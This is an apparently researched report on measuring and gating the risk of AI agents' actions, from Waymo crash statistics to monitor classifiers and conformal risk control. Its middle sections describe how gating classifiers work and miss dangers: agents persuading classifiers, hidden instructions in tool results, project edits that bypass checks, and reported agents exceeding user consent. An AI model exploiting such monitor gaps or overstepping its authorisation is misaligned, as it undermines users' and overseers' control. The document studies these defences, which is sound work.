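Butler and Finelli's conclusion also covers fault-tolerant software in which separate teams write two versions of a program. If each version fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million uses. Testers could confirm the first rate, but showing that the versions fail independently at very low rates would take another enormous test. An operator who has one language model check another faces the same problem, particularly if the two models learned from much the same data.

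Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguish between building a sufficiently reliable system and showing that it is reliable enough. The requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can do, more often because the reliability is hard to show than because it is hard to achieve. A system may therefore be as safe as its builders say without anyone being able to confirm it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that have scientific support as "relatively modest".

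Counting can still be worthwhile. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) showed that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He warned that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risks they could have measured.

### The driverless-car record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Few other autonomous machines have a long public record of both harms and distance travelled.

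*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places. Waymo supplied the mileage data, and the crash data came from reports that companies must file with the federal government. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, a suspected serious injury or airbag deployment. They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. They did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

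That interval means that the cars had between 1% and 13% as many of these crashes as human drivers, so the highest estimate is many times the lowest. The record is very strong evidence that the cars did better, but much weaker evidence about how many such crashes remain, which an operator with a threshold wants to know.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, checked the figures independently. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. An exact confidence interval on 64 crashes runs from about 1.0 to 1.6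 per million miles, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The IIHS results also show why the reference class matters. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. A San Francisco official who relied on the overall figure of 68% would overestimate the reduction in that city.

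Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics say comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows that automatic braking works. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) largely answers this objection by also comparing Waymo's cars with newer human-driven ones. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

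Waymo's latest figures are self-reported and based on a longer record. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human figure because drivers do not report every injury crash. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly 75%.

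An early comparison over 7.1 million miles had already found 80% fewer injury crashes. The extra miles have changed that estimate very little, but they have made it more precise and allowed researchers to study rarer harms. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that was the minimum for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, so it gives no rate for motorways.

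### Harms without a count of actions

Few AI agents have a record this good, and the number of actions is often missing. Three wrongly deleted files might be 3 in 300 deletions or 3 in 30 million. The federal crash data have this gap for every company except Waymo. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox. These companies do not have to report their mileage and do not publish it, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

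Researchers can still learn something from records of harms alone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, a comparison that doesn't require mileage data. An operator could use the same method to find out whether an agent's failures are mostly wrong payments or deletions. But a type of failure can become a smaller share of the total while its rate stays the same, if other types become more common. The mix helps an operator decide which failures to investigate first, but the gate cannot compare it with a threshold.

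Public databases of AI incidents can't supply a rate of harm either, because nobody counts how often people use the same kinds of system without incident. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects public reports of harm involving AI systems, and the OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. News coverage also favours striking cases, so a reporter may write about an agent that deletes a company's database, but probably not about one that refunds the wrong customer $40. The databases are still useful for the first step of the rule, defining harm, because they contain failures that an operator might not have thought of.

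Even compulsory reports need a lot of cleaning. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicates and then about a quarter of the remaining crashes, such as those where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. Of the 736 left, it judged only 22% serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Comparing all 736 with police reports of crashes by human drivers would have made the driverless cars' crash rate look more than four times as high as it was.

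Developers' logs of agent use have the opposite gap. A log can show exactly how many payments an agent sent, but it usually ends when the payment software confirms the transfer. Evidence of whether the money went to the right person appears later and elsewhere, often in the records of the customer's bank.

Published experiments count both the trials and the harms, but the researchers decide how often danger occurs. On the DTap benchmark, 16.5% of attacks succeeded against an agent protected by RATION. If 1 real task in 10,000 contained such an attack, attacks would succeed in about 1 task in 60,000. If 1 in 100 did, they would succeed in about 1 in 600. The operator can't learn from the experiment which figure is closer. Many experiments are also small. In the web test where RATION had no unsafe runs in 12, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate is still 22%.

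### Harm that nobody reports or finds in time

A count of harms includes only those that someone noticed. IIHS estimates that people never report about half of road crashes and a third of crashes with injuries. Mistaken refunds probably go unreported even more often, because customers who receive one have an incentive to keep quiet, while those who don't get a refund will complain.

The company can work out how much unreported harm would change its decision. At the threshold of 0.4%, 80 of its 20,000 refunds would be harmful. It knows of four, so it would have missed the other 76, or 95% of the total. That is unlikely for ordinary mistakes but possible for a well-organised fraud. The company can check by picking 750 past refunds at random and investigating each one thoroughly. If none is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% for the rate of harm. This is better evidence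 than a much longer record of refunds that nobody complained about.

Some harm also takes time to appear. If a thief redirects a customer's monthly payment, the customer may not notice until the next one fails to arrive. Suppose the agent made 100 of its 300 bank-detail changes in the past month. The company does not yet know how those turned out, and counting them as harmless makes the record look better than it is. Counting only the 200 older changes raises the upper limit from 1% to 1.5%. The problem is greatest when an agent's use is growing fast, because most of its actions are always recent. The operator should set a waiting period for each type of action and exclude newer cases from both the number of harmful actions and the total.

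### Blocked actions

A gate affects the record that the company later uses to judge it. When the gate blocks a refund, nobody learns whether that refund would have caused harm. If the gate has always blocked refunds above $300, the record shows only how safe the smaller refunds are. The company cannot use that record to justify raising the limit to $1,000 or to find out how many of the blocked refunds were harmless.

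Escalation helps only in part, because the company eventually sees the result of a held refund only if a reviewer approves it. When the reviewer refuses, the company has just the reviewer's opinion, and a record that counts every refusal as a prevented harm will make both the gate and the reviewer look better than they are.

Developers of driverless cars have a similar problem when they test with a person at the wheel, because the driver takes over before a crash can happen. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse the incident afterwards to work out what the car would have done. This kind of analysis is easy for some agent actions. The company can run a blocked database command on a copy of the database to see what it deletes, or check the order and delivery record to see whether a customer was owed a refund. It is harder when a customer's bank details are to be changed, because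 a copy of the database won't show whether the request came from the customer or from a thief.

Another method is to let a few blocked actions through at random. Suppose the gate has blocked 1,000 refunds and the company releases 50 of them. If two prove harmful, the estimated rate among blocked refunds is 4%, with an exact interval of about 0.5% to 14%. The whole interval is above the 0.4% threshold, so blocking these refunds was justified. The test costs about $1,000 in wrong refunds. The choice must be random, because a manager who picks the 50 that look safest will underestimate the rate. The method is suitable only where the company bears the losses and can afford them, so it would be wrong to run the same test on bank details at the customers' expense.

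### Rare, very large losses

An operator that limits expected loss can use the average loss per past action instead of estimating the probability. This works well for refunds, where each error costs about the same, but it can fail badly when a few losses are far larger than the rest.

A hypothetical agent makes a $100 mistake in 1% of its actions and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per action of making a $1 million error. The small mistakes cost an average of $1 per action and the large error $100, so the expected loss is $101 per action. But there is a 37% chance that a record of 10,000 actions doesn't include the large error. A company with such a record would see an average loss of about $1 per action and conclude that the agent was about a hundred times safer than it is. If the error has happened once, the average will be roughly right, but managers may dismiss the error as a freak event.

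A confidence interval on the average does not help much, because the usual formula uses the spread of the losses in the record. If the record has no large loss, the spread is small and so is the interval. Estimating the probability of a large loss separately is safer, using the rule of three if there have been none, and basing the size of the loss on something other than past losses. For a payment agent, this could be the most that the account can hold or that the bank will transfer in a day. Here, 10,000 actions without a large loss put its probability below 0.03%. Multiplying that by $1 million gives an upper limit of $300 per action, which is high but not misleading. Lowering the bank's daily transfer limit to $10,000 would reduce the figure to $3 without any better evidence about the agent.

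### Records from earlier versions

The 20,000 refunds are a record of one agent. If the company replaces the language model, rewrites the instructions or gives the agent a new tool, the next refund comes from a different agent. The new version may be better on average and still make a kind of mistake the old one never made.

The cautious approach is to restart the count for the new version. This is cheap for refunds, since checking the first 750 at $2 each costs $1,500. If all of them are harmless, the upper limit returns to 0.4%. An agent with the old rate of 0.02% would have about an 86% chance of passing this check. For bank details, the company loses little by restarting, because 300 cases were too few anyway.

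Discarding the old record wastes some information, because the new agent uses the same payment system and serves the same customers. The company could instead give each old case less weight. If ten old refunds count as one new refund, the old record becomes 0.4 harmful cases in 2,000, which the company can add to the new count in the beta-binomial formula. The weight of one tenth is a judgement, however, and for rare harms it can determine the result, as a prior can. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* deals with a related problem for insurers, who must price a driverless car's risk when its driving conditions change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later research that allows for a change in the car or its use, but says that strong claims remain hard to prove.

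Replaying old requests can show how much a new version of an agent differs from the old one. The company gives the new version the same 20,000 refund requests, without letting it pay anyone, and compares its decisions with the old ones. If the two versions differ on 100 requests, reviewers need to check only those 100, because the company already knows the outcomes of the others. This is much faster than waiting for 20,000 new refunds. Replaying works less well for long tasks, where one different step early on leads to a situation that the old agent never faced. It also misses any new methods that fraudsters develop once they learn which requests the new version accepts.

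## Scoring each proposed action with a model

A risk estimate based on counts from records is the same for every action in a reference class. A refund for a parcel that never arrived gets the same estimate, 0.02%, as a refund that the agent proposes because of an instruction hidden in an email. A language model can read the customer's request alongside the proposed refund and may notice that they don't match. It will also score an action with no track record, such as the first account closure, but that doesn't show that it can judge such a case.

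Most public evidence about this method comes from programming agents, whose developers have started to replace the person who approved each command with a second model.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accepted 93% of these requests, and some stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a separate language model, called the classifier, decides instead.

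Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. A count would have been little help, because assigning a role is routine. Only a comparison with the request showed that this role went too far.

Many actions skip the classifier, according to *Permission modes* in Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code first applies the user's rules allowing or forbidding particular actions. It then permits reading, as well as editing files in the project folder, with a few exceptions such as protected files. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can review them in the project's version history. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including operating system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto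 mode also suspends any user rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, since the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could persuade the classifier to permit a deletion by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes the results of the agent's searches and commands, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. The drawback is that if the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

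In a test, the classifier did worse when Anthropic put the explanations and results back. A version that read only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Claude Code has since started giving the classifier a few extra facts, such as whether a command could discard changes not yet committed to the version history.

The classifier starts with a quick check, which answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons before it decides. After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. In an unattended run, no user is there to approve them, so the March version of Claude Code ended the run at this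 point. The current version refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so the agent can keep trying.

The classifier compares the action with a written list of dangerous kinds of behaviour and determines whether the user authorised it. An operator can edit the list, but because the classifier outputs a verdict without a probability of harm, the operator can't set a risk limit of 0.4% for refunds and 0.004% for bank details.

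OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its programming agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer also reads the agent's tool results and its messages to the user. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but an attacker's hidden text can also reach it.

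An early version of the Codex reviewer approved an action only if its risk score was below 80, according to *Add guardian approval MVP*, the description of a code change in a public copy of the Codex software. Such a score isn't a probability unless someone has compared it with outcomes.

### Missed dangers and blocked work

Anthropic's evaluation in March measured false positives, which are harmless actions that the gate blocks, and false negatives, which are dangerous actions that it lets through.

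| Test cases | Number | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' real actions | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the request | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cleared most of the harmless actions that the quick check had flagged, but it also cleared some dangerous ones.

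The 17% figure comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. One user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A customer-service agent would face the same difficulty if a customer wrote "please sort out my payments", which is not clearly a request to change bank details. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

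As with the attack benchmarks, the risk depends on how often the proposed actions are dangerous. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 are. At the published rates, the classifier would let through about 2 of them and block about 40 harmless actions, so about 0.017% of the permitted actions would be dangerous. If 100 of the 10,000 were dangerous, the same classifier would leave that share at about 0.17%. The operator can only learn the rate of dangerous proposals from records, so they are still needed when using a model.

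In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed about four in five dangerous actions. The tasks made the user's aim clear but not how much the agent was allowed to change, so they focused on consent, where the classifier is weakest. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Agents often made such edits when the usual command was unavailable. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different kinds of work tested. An operator whose users give vague instructions should expect more misses than Anthropic's figure suggests.

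OpenAI's published figures have a similar limitation. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the Codex reviewer blocked 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far. It approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI, but readers cannot calculate a false-positive rate without knowing how many of the remaining 0.9% were harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers found ways to mislead it.

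Tests with attackers can also look more conclusive than they are. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Repeats of one scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 4%, compared with about 0.4% for 720 independent attempts. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the test shows very little about how much protection the classifier added.

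In another test, the AI safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier, partly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting.

### Commands whose text hides their effect

A classifier that reads only the proposed command can't tell whether it is safe when its effect depends on the project's files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project, the command deletes only files that the computer can make again. In another, a project file redefines the command so that it deletes the source code and its history.

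Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files the command changes, which passwords it reads and what it tries to send. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which they had hidden something harmful inside a tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each dangerous task had a version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of those. One of the six systems was auto mode, but they ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result doesn't measure how well it works with Anthropic's own classifier.

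The method depends on being able to undo the command. Caper cuts off network access during the trial run because it can't undo anything sent to another computer. An operator could use the method to preview the deletion of customer records. It would be much less useful for a bank transfer, because a trial run shows the amount and the account number but not whether the account belongs to a thief.

### Human reviewers on the same commands

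The classifier's false-negative rates should be compared with those of the person it replaces. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring.

The testers blocked 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

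Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. So if people like these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode let through, they would have caught only about 5% of its misses.

Anthropic was studying its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether noticing one would have made a tester more alert. Anthropic doesn't report how often harmless commands were blocked, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, so they did little to test the classifier's known weakness, which is deciding what the user has agreed to.

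Even so, the gap is very large, and reviewers' behaviour outside the study is consistent with it. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people pay attention when a decision is larger and less frequent.

If reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful refunds, the company's cost formula would give a refund threshold of 2 / (500 × 0.136), or about 2.9%, up from 0.4%. Escalating more actions might tire the reviewers and lower their catch rate further. How well people review rare and unfamiliar cases is a separate question, which matters most for novel tasks.

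Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have had different tasks, and because a language model rated the harm.

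### Knowing about a danger and avoiding it

If a language model can recognise a dangerous command, letting the agent check its own actions might be simpler. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by building three tests from each of 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky in a simulated environment.

The knowledge test measured whether a model could recognize a risk from a short general description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they mattered. Models passed more than 98% of the time. The identification test used the full record of the agent's steps instead, and pass rates ranged from about 60% to 88%. In the execution test, the model took over as the agent just before the risky step, and it chose a completely safe course in only about 5% to 26% of cases.

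The figures in the execution test are low partly because Tang and colleagues kept only situations in which some agent had already gone wrong. The high figures in the knowledge test are also weaker evidence than they appear, because every case was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But among the models tested, the gap between spotting a risk and avoiding it was not clearly smaller for the more capable ones.

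Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action, after converting the detailed record into a general description like those in the knowledge test. This raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14% to 69% across eight models. Telling the agent to be careful worked less well for every model. These results support a gate outside the agent, even when both use the same model. However, about 3 cases in 10 still failed with the separate review.

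### Asking a model for a probability

To apply a numerical threshold, an operator could ask the model how likely an action is to cause harm. The answers should be calibrated, so that about 1% of the actions rated at 1% risk cause harm. They should also be higher for dangerous actions than for harmless ones, a property researchers call discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. An estimator that gave 0.02% for every refund would be calibrated on the company's record, but it couldn't distinguish the four harmful refunds from the rest.

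The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed rate. It can be misleading when harm is rare. An estimator that assigned every refund a 0% probability of harm would have an error of only 0.02 percentage points, although it would permit every harmful refund.

Models' stated confidence is often too high and too coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work from 2024 by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. If a model is "95% sure" that a refund is legitimate, the implied risk is 5%, more than 12 times the threshold of 0.4%. The next step up is 100%, which implies no risk, so answers in multiples of 5 can't distinguish a refund whose risk is just below the threshold from one whose risk is just above it.

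Asking the model again doesn't solve the problem, because consistent estimates can still be poorly calibrated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how models use words for probability, found that consistency and calibration were only loosely related and that larger models were not reliably better calibrated. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, attributes poor calibration to learning from text, which shows models how people express confidence but not how often those people are right.

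A model's stated probability can also change while the evidence stays the same. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four recent models how likely proposed code changes were to fail a set of tests. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad change was as bad as rejecting a good one. In the other, it was ten times as bad, which lowered the probability of failure at which a change should be rejected from 50% to 1/11, or about 9.1%. The code and the other evidence were identical in both versions, so the models' estimates should have been the same.

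The risk estimate moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For three of the four models, this was clearly more than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. In one set of cases, Mistral's model gave the exact threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 answers when the prompt contained that number, and in none of 80 when it did not.

With the higher cost in the prompt, all four models did worse than rejecting every change would have. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and had ordinary code apply the 9.1% threshold. Losses fell for all four models, but only to about the level of rejecting everything. The figures don't carry over to refunds, because half of the code changes were faulty by design and failing a test is not the same as causing harm. For refunds too, though, the operator should probably keep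 the costs and the threshold out of the estimator's prompt and apply them in the gate.

Training a model on outcomes can produce much better estimates. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on the probability that a robot pushing a cube would cause a hazard. They knew the true probabilities because they had simulated every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. A small language model trained on these results was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

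The model's accuracy depended on the kind of layout. When Shi and colleagues varied the distance to the edge of the table, the average error was 29 points, hardly better than giving the same answer every time. Further training on comparisons, in which a judge picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened, also made the estimates worse. The model moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that had not occurred in any of the 80 simulations. An outcome that never happens can still win a comparison if it is closer than the alternative to what did happen. With the old threshold still in place, the model then rejected pushes that were safe enough to allow. Shi and colleagues tested only one small model on one task, but developers often train language models on comparisons, so an operator shouldn't assume that estimates remain accurate after such training.

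An average error of 2.4 points would be six times the company's refund threshold of 0.4%. But *Bellman Language Models* (2026) shows that an error changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. If a refund's true risk is 2% and the model estimates 5%, the gate still correctly escalates it. An estimate of 0.1% would let it through. When the threshold is very low, even a small underestimate can have this effect.

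Some designs train a separate model to produce a risk score. *CORA* (2026) does this for agents that operate mobile phones, because written explanations of risk can be poorly calibrated. *NEXUS* (2026) scores an agent's whole plan from features such as its length and the number of irreversible steps. It then adjusts the scores to match the share of unsafe plans in a set of labelled examples, which cut the calibration error to less than a sixth of its original value. But the dataset had only 428 synthetic plans, and about 64 of them were for the final test, far fewer than the 750 clean cases needed for a threshold of 0.4%.

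## Calibrating the cut-off on labelled actions

An operator can use a risk score without treating it as a probability, by checking how much harm each possible cut-off would have let through among past actions with known outcomes. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) turns this check into a mathematical guarantee.

### Choosing the cut-off

The operator scores *n* labelled actions, meaning past actions it knows to be harmful or harmless. It also sets a target, the highest average rate of permitted harm it will accept. It then chooses the largest cut-off at which

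**(harmful actions permitted + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target.**

Suppose the company calibrates the cut-off on its 1,000 refunds to new accounts. Three were harmful, and a model scored them 0.35, 0.62 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Cut-off | Harmful refunds permitted | (Harmful + 1) / 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.35 to just under 0.62 | 1 | 0.20% |
| 0.62 to just under 0.90 | 2 | 0.30% |
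| 0.90 or higher | 3 | 0.40% |

For a target of 0.2%, the company sets the cut-off just below 0.62. If no cut-off met the target, the gate would escalate everything.

The numerator includes an extra 1 because the company doesn't yet know whether the next refund is harmful. If it did know, it could choose the largest cut-off at which harmful permitted refunds made up at most 0.2% of all 1,001. The chance that the new refund is both harmful and permitted would then be at most 0.2%, provided it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. Because the company doesn't know, it counts the new refund as harmful and permitted, which can lower the cut-off but never raise it. A lower cut-off never permits more harmful refunds, so the 0.2% limit still holds.

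The guarantee holds even if the score is inaccurate, but a poor score leads to more escalation. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, using detectors that look for tampering in an agent's tool calls, such as a changed payment recipient. With both a mediocre detector and a much better one, the rate of tampered recipients that got through was at most 0.3%, against a target of 2%. In a harder test with disguised attacks, one detector was almost useless. Calibration still kept the rate within the target, but only by changing or blocking 84% of the harmless fields.

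### Exchangeability

The guarantee depends on the new action being equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines it as the joint probability distribution staying the same under any reordering. If someone shuffled the 1,001 refunds and removed the dates, nothing about them would suggest which one came last.

Refunds that arrive independently from an unchanging mix of customers meet this condition. They stop meeting it if fraudsters find a new trick or the company replaces the agent. The labelled set must also include the kinds of refund that an earlier gate blocked, and the company may not know the outcomes of those.

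A thousand steps from 50 tasks are weaker evidence than a thousand steps from separate tasks, because steps in the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When a session contains several similar fields, Rahman and colleagues recommend using one field of each type or treating the whole session as one case.

When the assumption holds, the method works as the mathematics predicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to find polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp tissue. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images into calibration and test sets, it missed 9.87% on average. Random division makes the two sets exchangeable, but an operator can't arrange this for future customers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated cut-offs for language-model answers on one dataset and applied them to another. The cut-offs failed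 to meet the target in 14 of 16 transfers, all to datasets where the model's overall error rate was above the target.

### How many labels a target needs

Even if no harmful action gets through, the left side of the formula is 1 / (*n* + 1), so each target needs a minimum number of labels. This minimum is about a third of the number that the rule of three requires for 95% confidence.

| Target | Minimum labels | Clean cases for 95% confidence |
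|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 300 |
| 0.4% | 249 | 750 |
| 0.004% | 24,999 | 75,000 |

At 300 changes of bank details a year, the company would need 83 years of labels instead of 250 years of clean cases.

The conformal method needs fewer labelled actions because its guarantee is weaker. As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee is an average over the new case and the calibration data, so it includes all the sets of labels that the company might have collected but didn't.

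Suppose the true rate of harm for changes to bank details is 1 in 10,000, which is 2.5 times the limit of 0.004%, and every change gets the same score. About 8% of the time, a set of 24,999 labels would contain no harm, and the gate would permit everything. The other 92% of the time, the set would contain at least one harmful change, and the gate would escalate everything. The average rate of permitted harm would be 8% of 0.01%, or about 0.0008%, well within the limit. But a company with one of the sets without harm would be running at 2.5 times its limit without knowing it.

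A company that calibrates once and relies on the result for years should therefore ask for confidence in its own cut-off. Rahman and colleagues give a version of the method that provides this, which needs about 300 labels for a 1% target at 95% confidence.

### CORA and the Phone-Harm benchmark

*CORA* applies conformal risk control to agents that operate mobile phones by tapping, typing and swiping. Its risk model, the Guardian, takes the user's goal, the current screen, the recent steps and the proposed action as input, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. When the score is above the calibrated cut-off, a second model, the Diagnostician, generates an explanation of the danger and selects whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or make the agent reconsider.

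Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen only as evidence, so text in a pop-up should not count as a new instruction. At a cut-off of 0.7, this separation reduced harmful steps from 5.58% to 1.30% of all steps. Without it, CORA's risk score was worse, but calibration to a 5% target compensated by lowering the cut-off from 0.952 to 0.378, a stricter setting that kept harm at 4.19%.

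*CORA* also introduces Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps and 150 harmless tasks for comparison. In a third of the harmful tasks the user asks for something harmful, in another third the screen shows malicious or distracting content, and in the rest the agent makes a dangerous mistake. The demonstrations on the project page include a request to give someone editing access to a password document, a pop-up demanding a password by text message, and a one-tap purchase. A language model judged whether each step was harmful. *CORA* reports that the model agreed well with human annotators but gives no figure.

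The table compares CORA with AutoGLM, an unguarded phone agent, on the harmful tasks.

| Measure | AutoGLM | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate (share of all steps) | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Goal achievement | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| Harmful share of steps carried out | 6.42% | 5.34% |
| Over-intervention | 1.6% | 19.2% |

CORA had a higher harm rate than the unguarded agent. Its developers point to its much higher goal achievement, but they define this as the share of steps carried out, not of tasks completed. It is also unclear why an agent with no guard would carry out only 44.4% of its steps.

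A slightly smaller share of the steps CORA carried out were harmful, but even this comparison is doubtful. For GPT-5, another agent in the test, the reported share of harmful steps is 0.34% among steps carried out and 0.40% among all steps. By the paper's definitions, the first figure can't be smaller than the second.

"Over-intervention" is also a misleading name, because the paper defines it as the share of steps sent to the Diagnostician. Some of the interventions behind the 19.2% rate on harmful tasks were justified. The rate on harmless tasks, 0.42% or about one step in 240, is a better measure of false alarms. On another benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA caught 76.5% of the dangerous cases but also flagged 53.9% of the harmless ones, so operators can't assume a rate as low as 0.42% without testing CORA on their own tasks.

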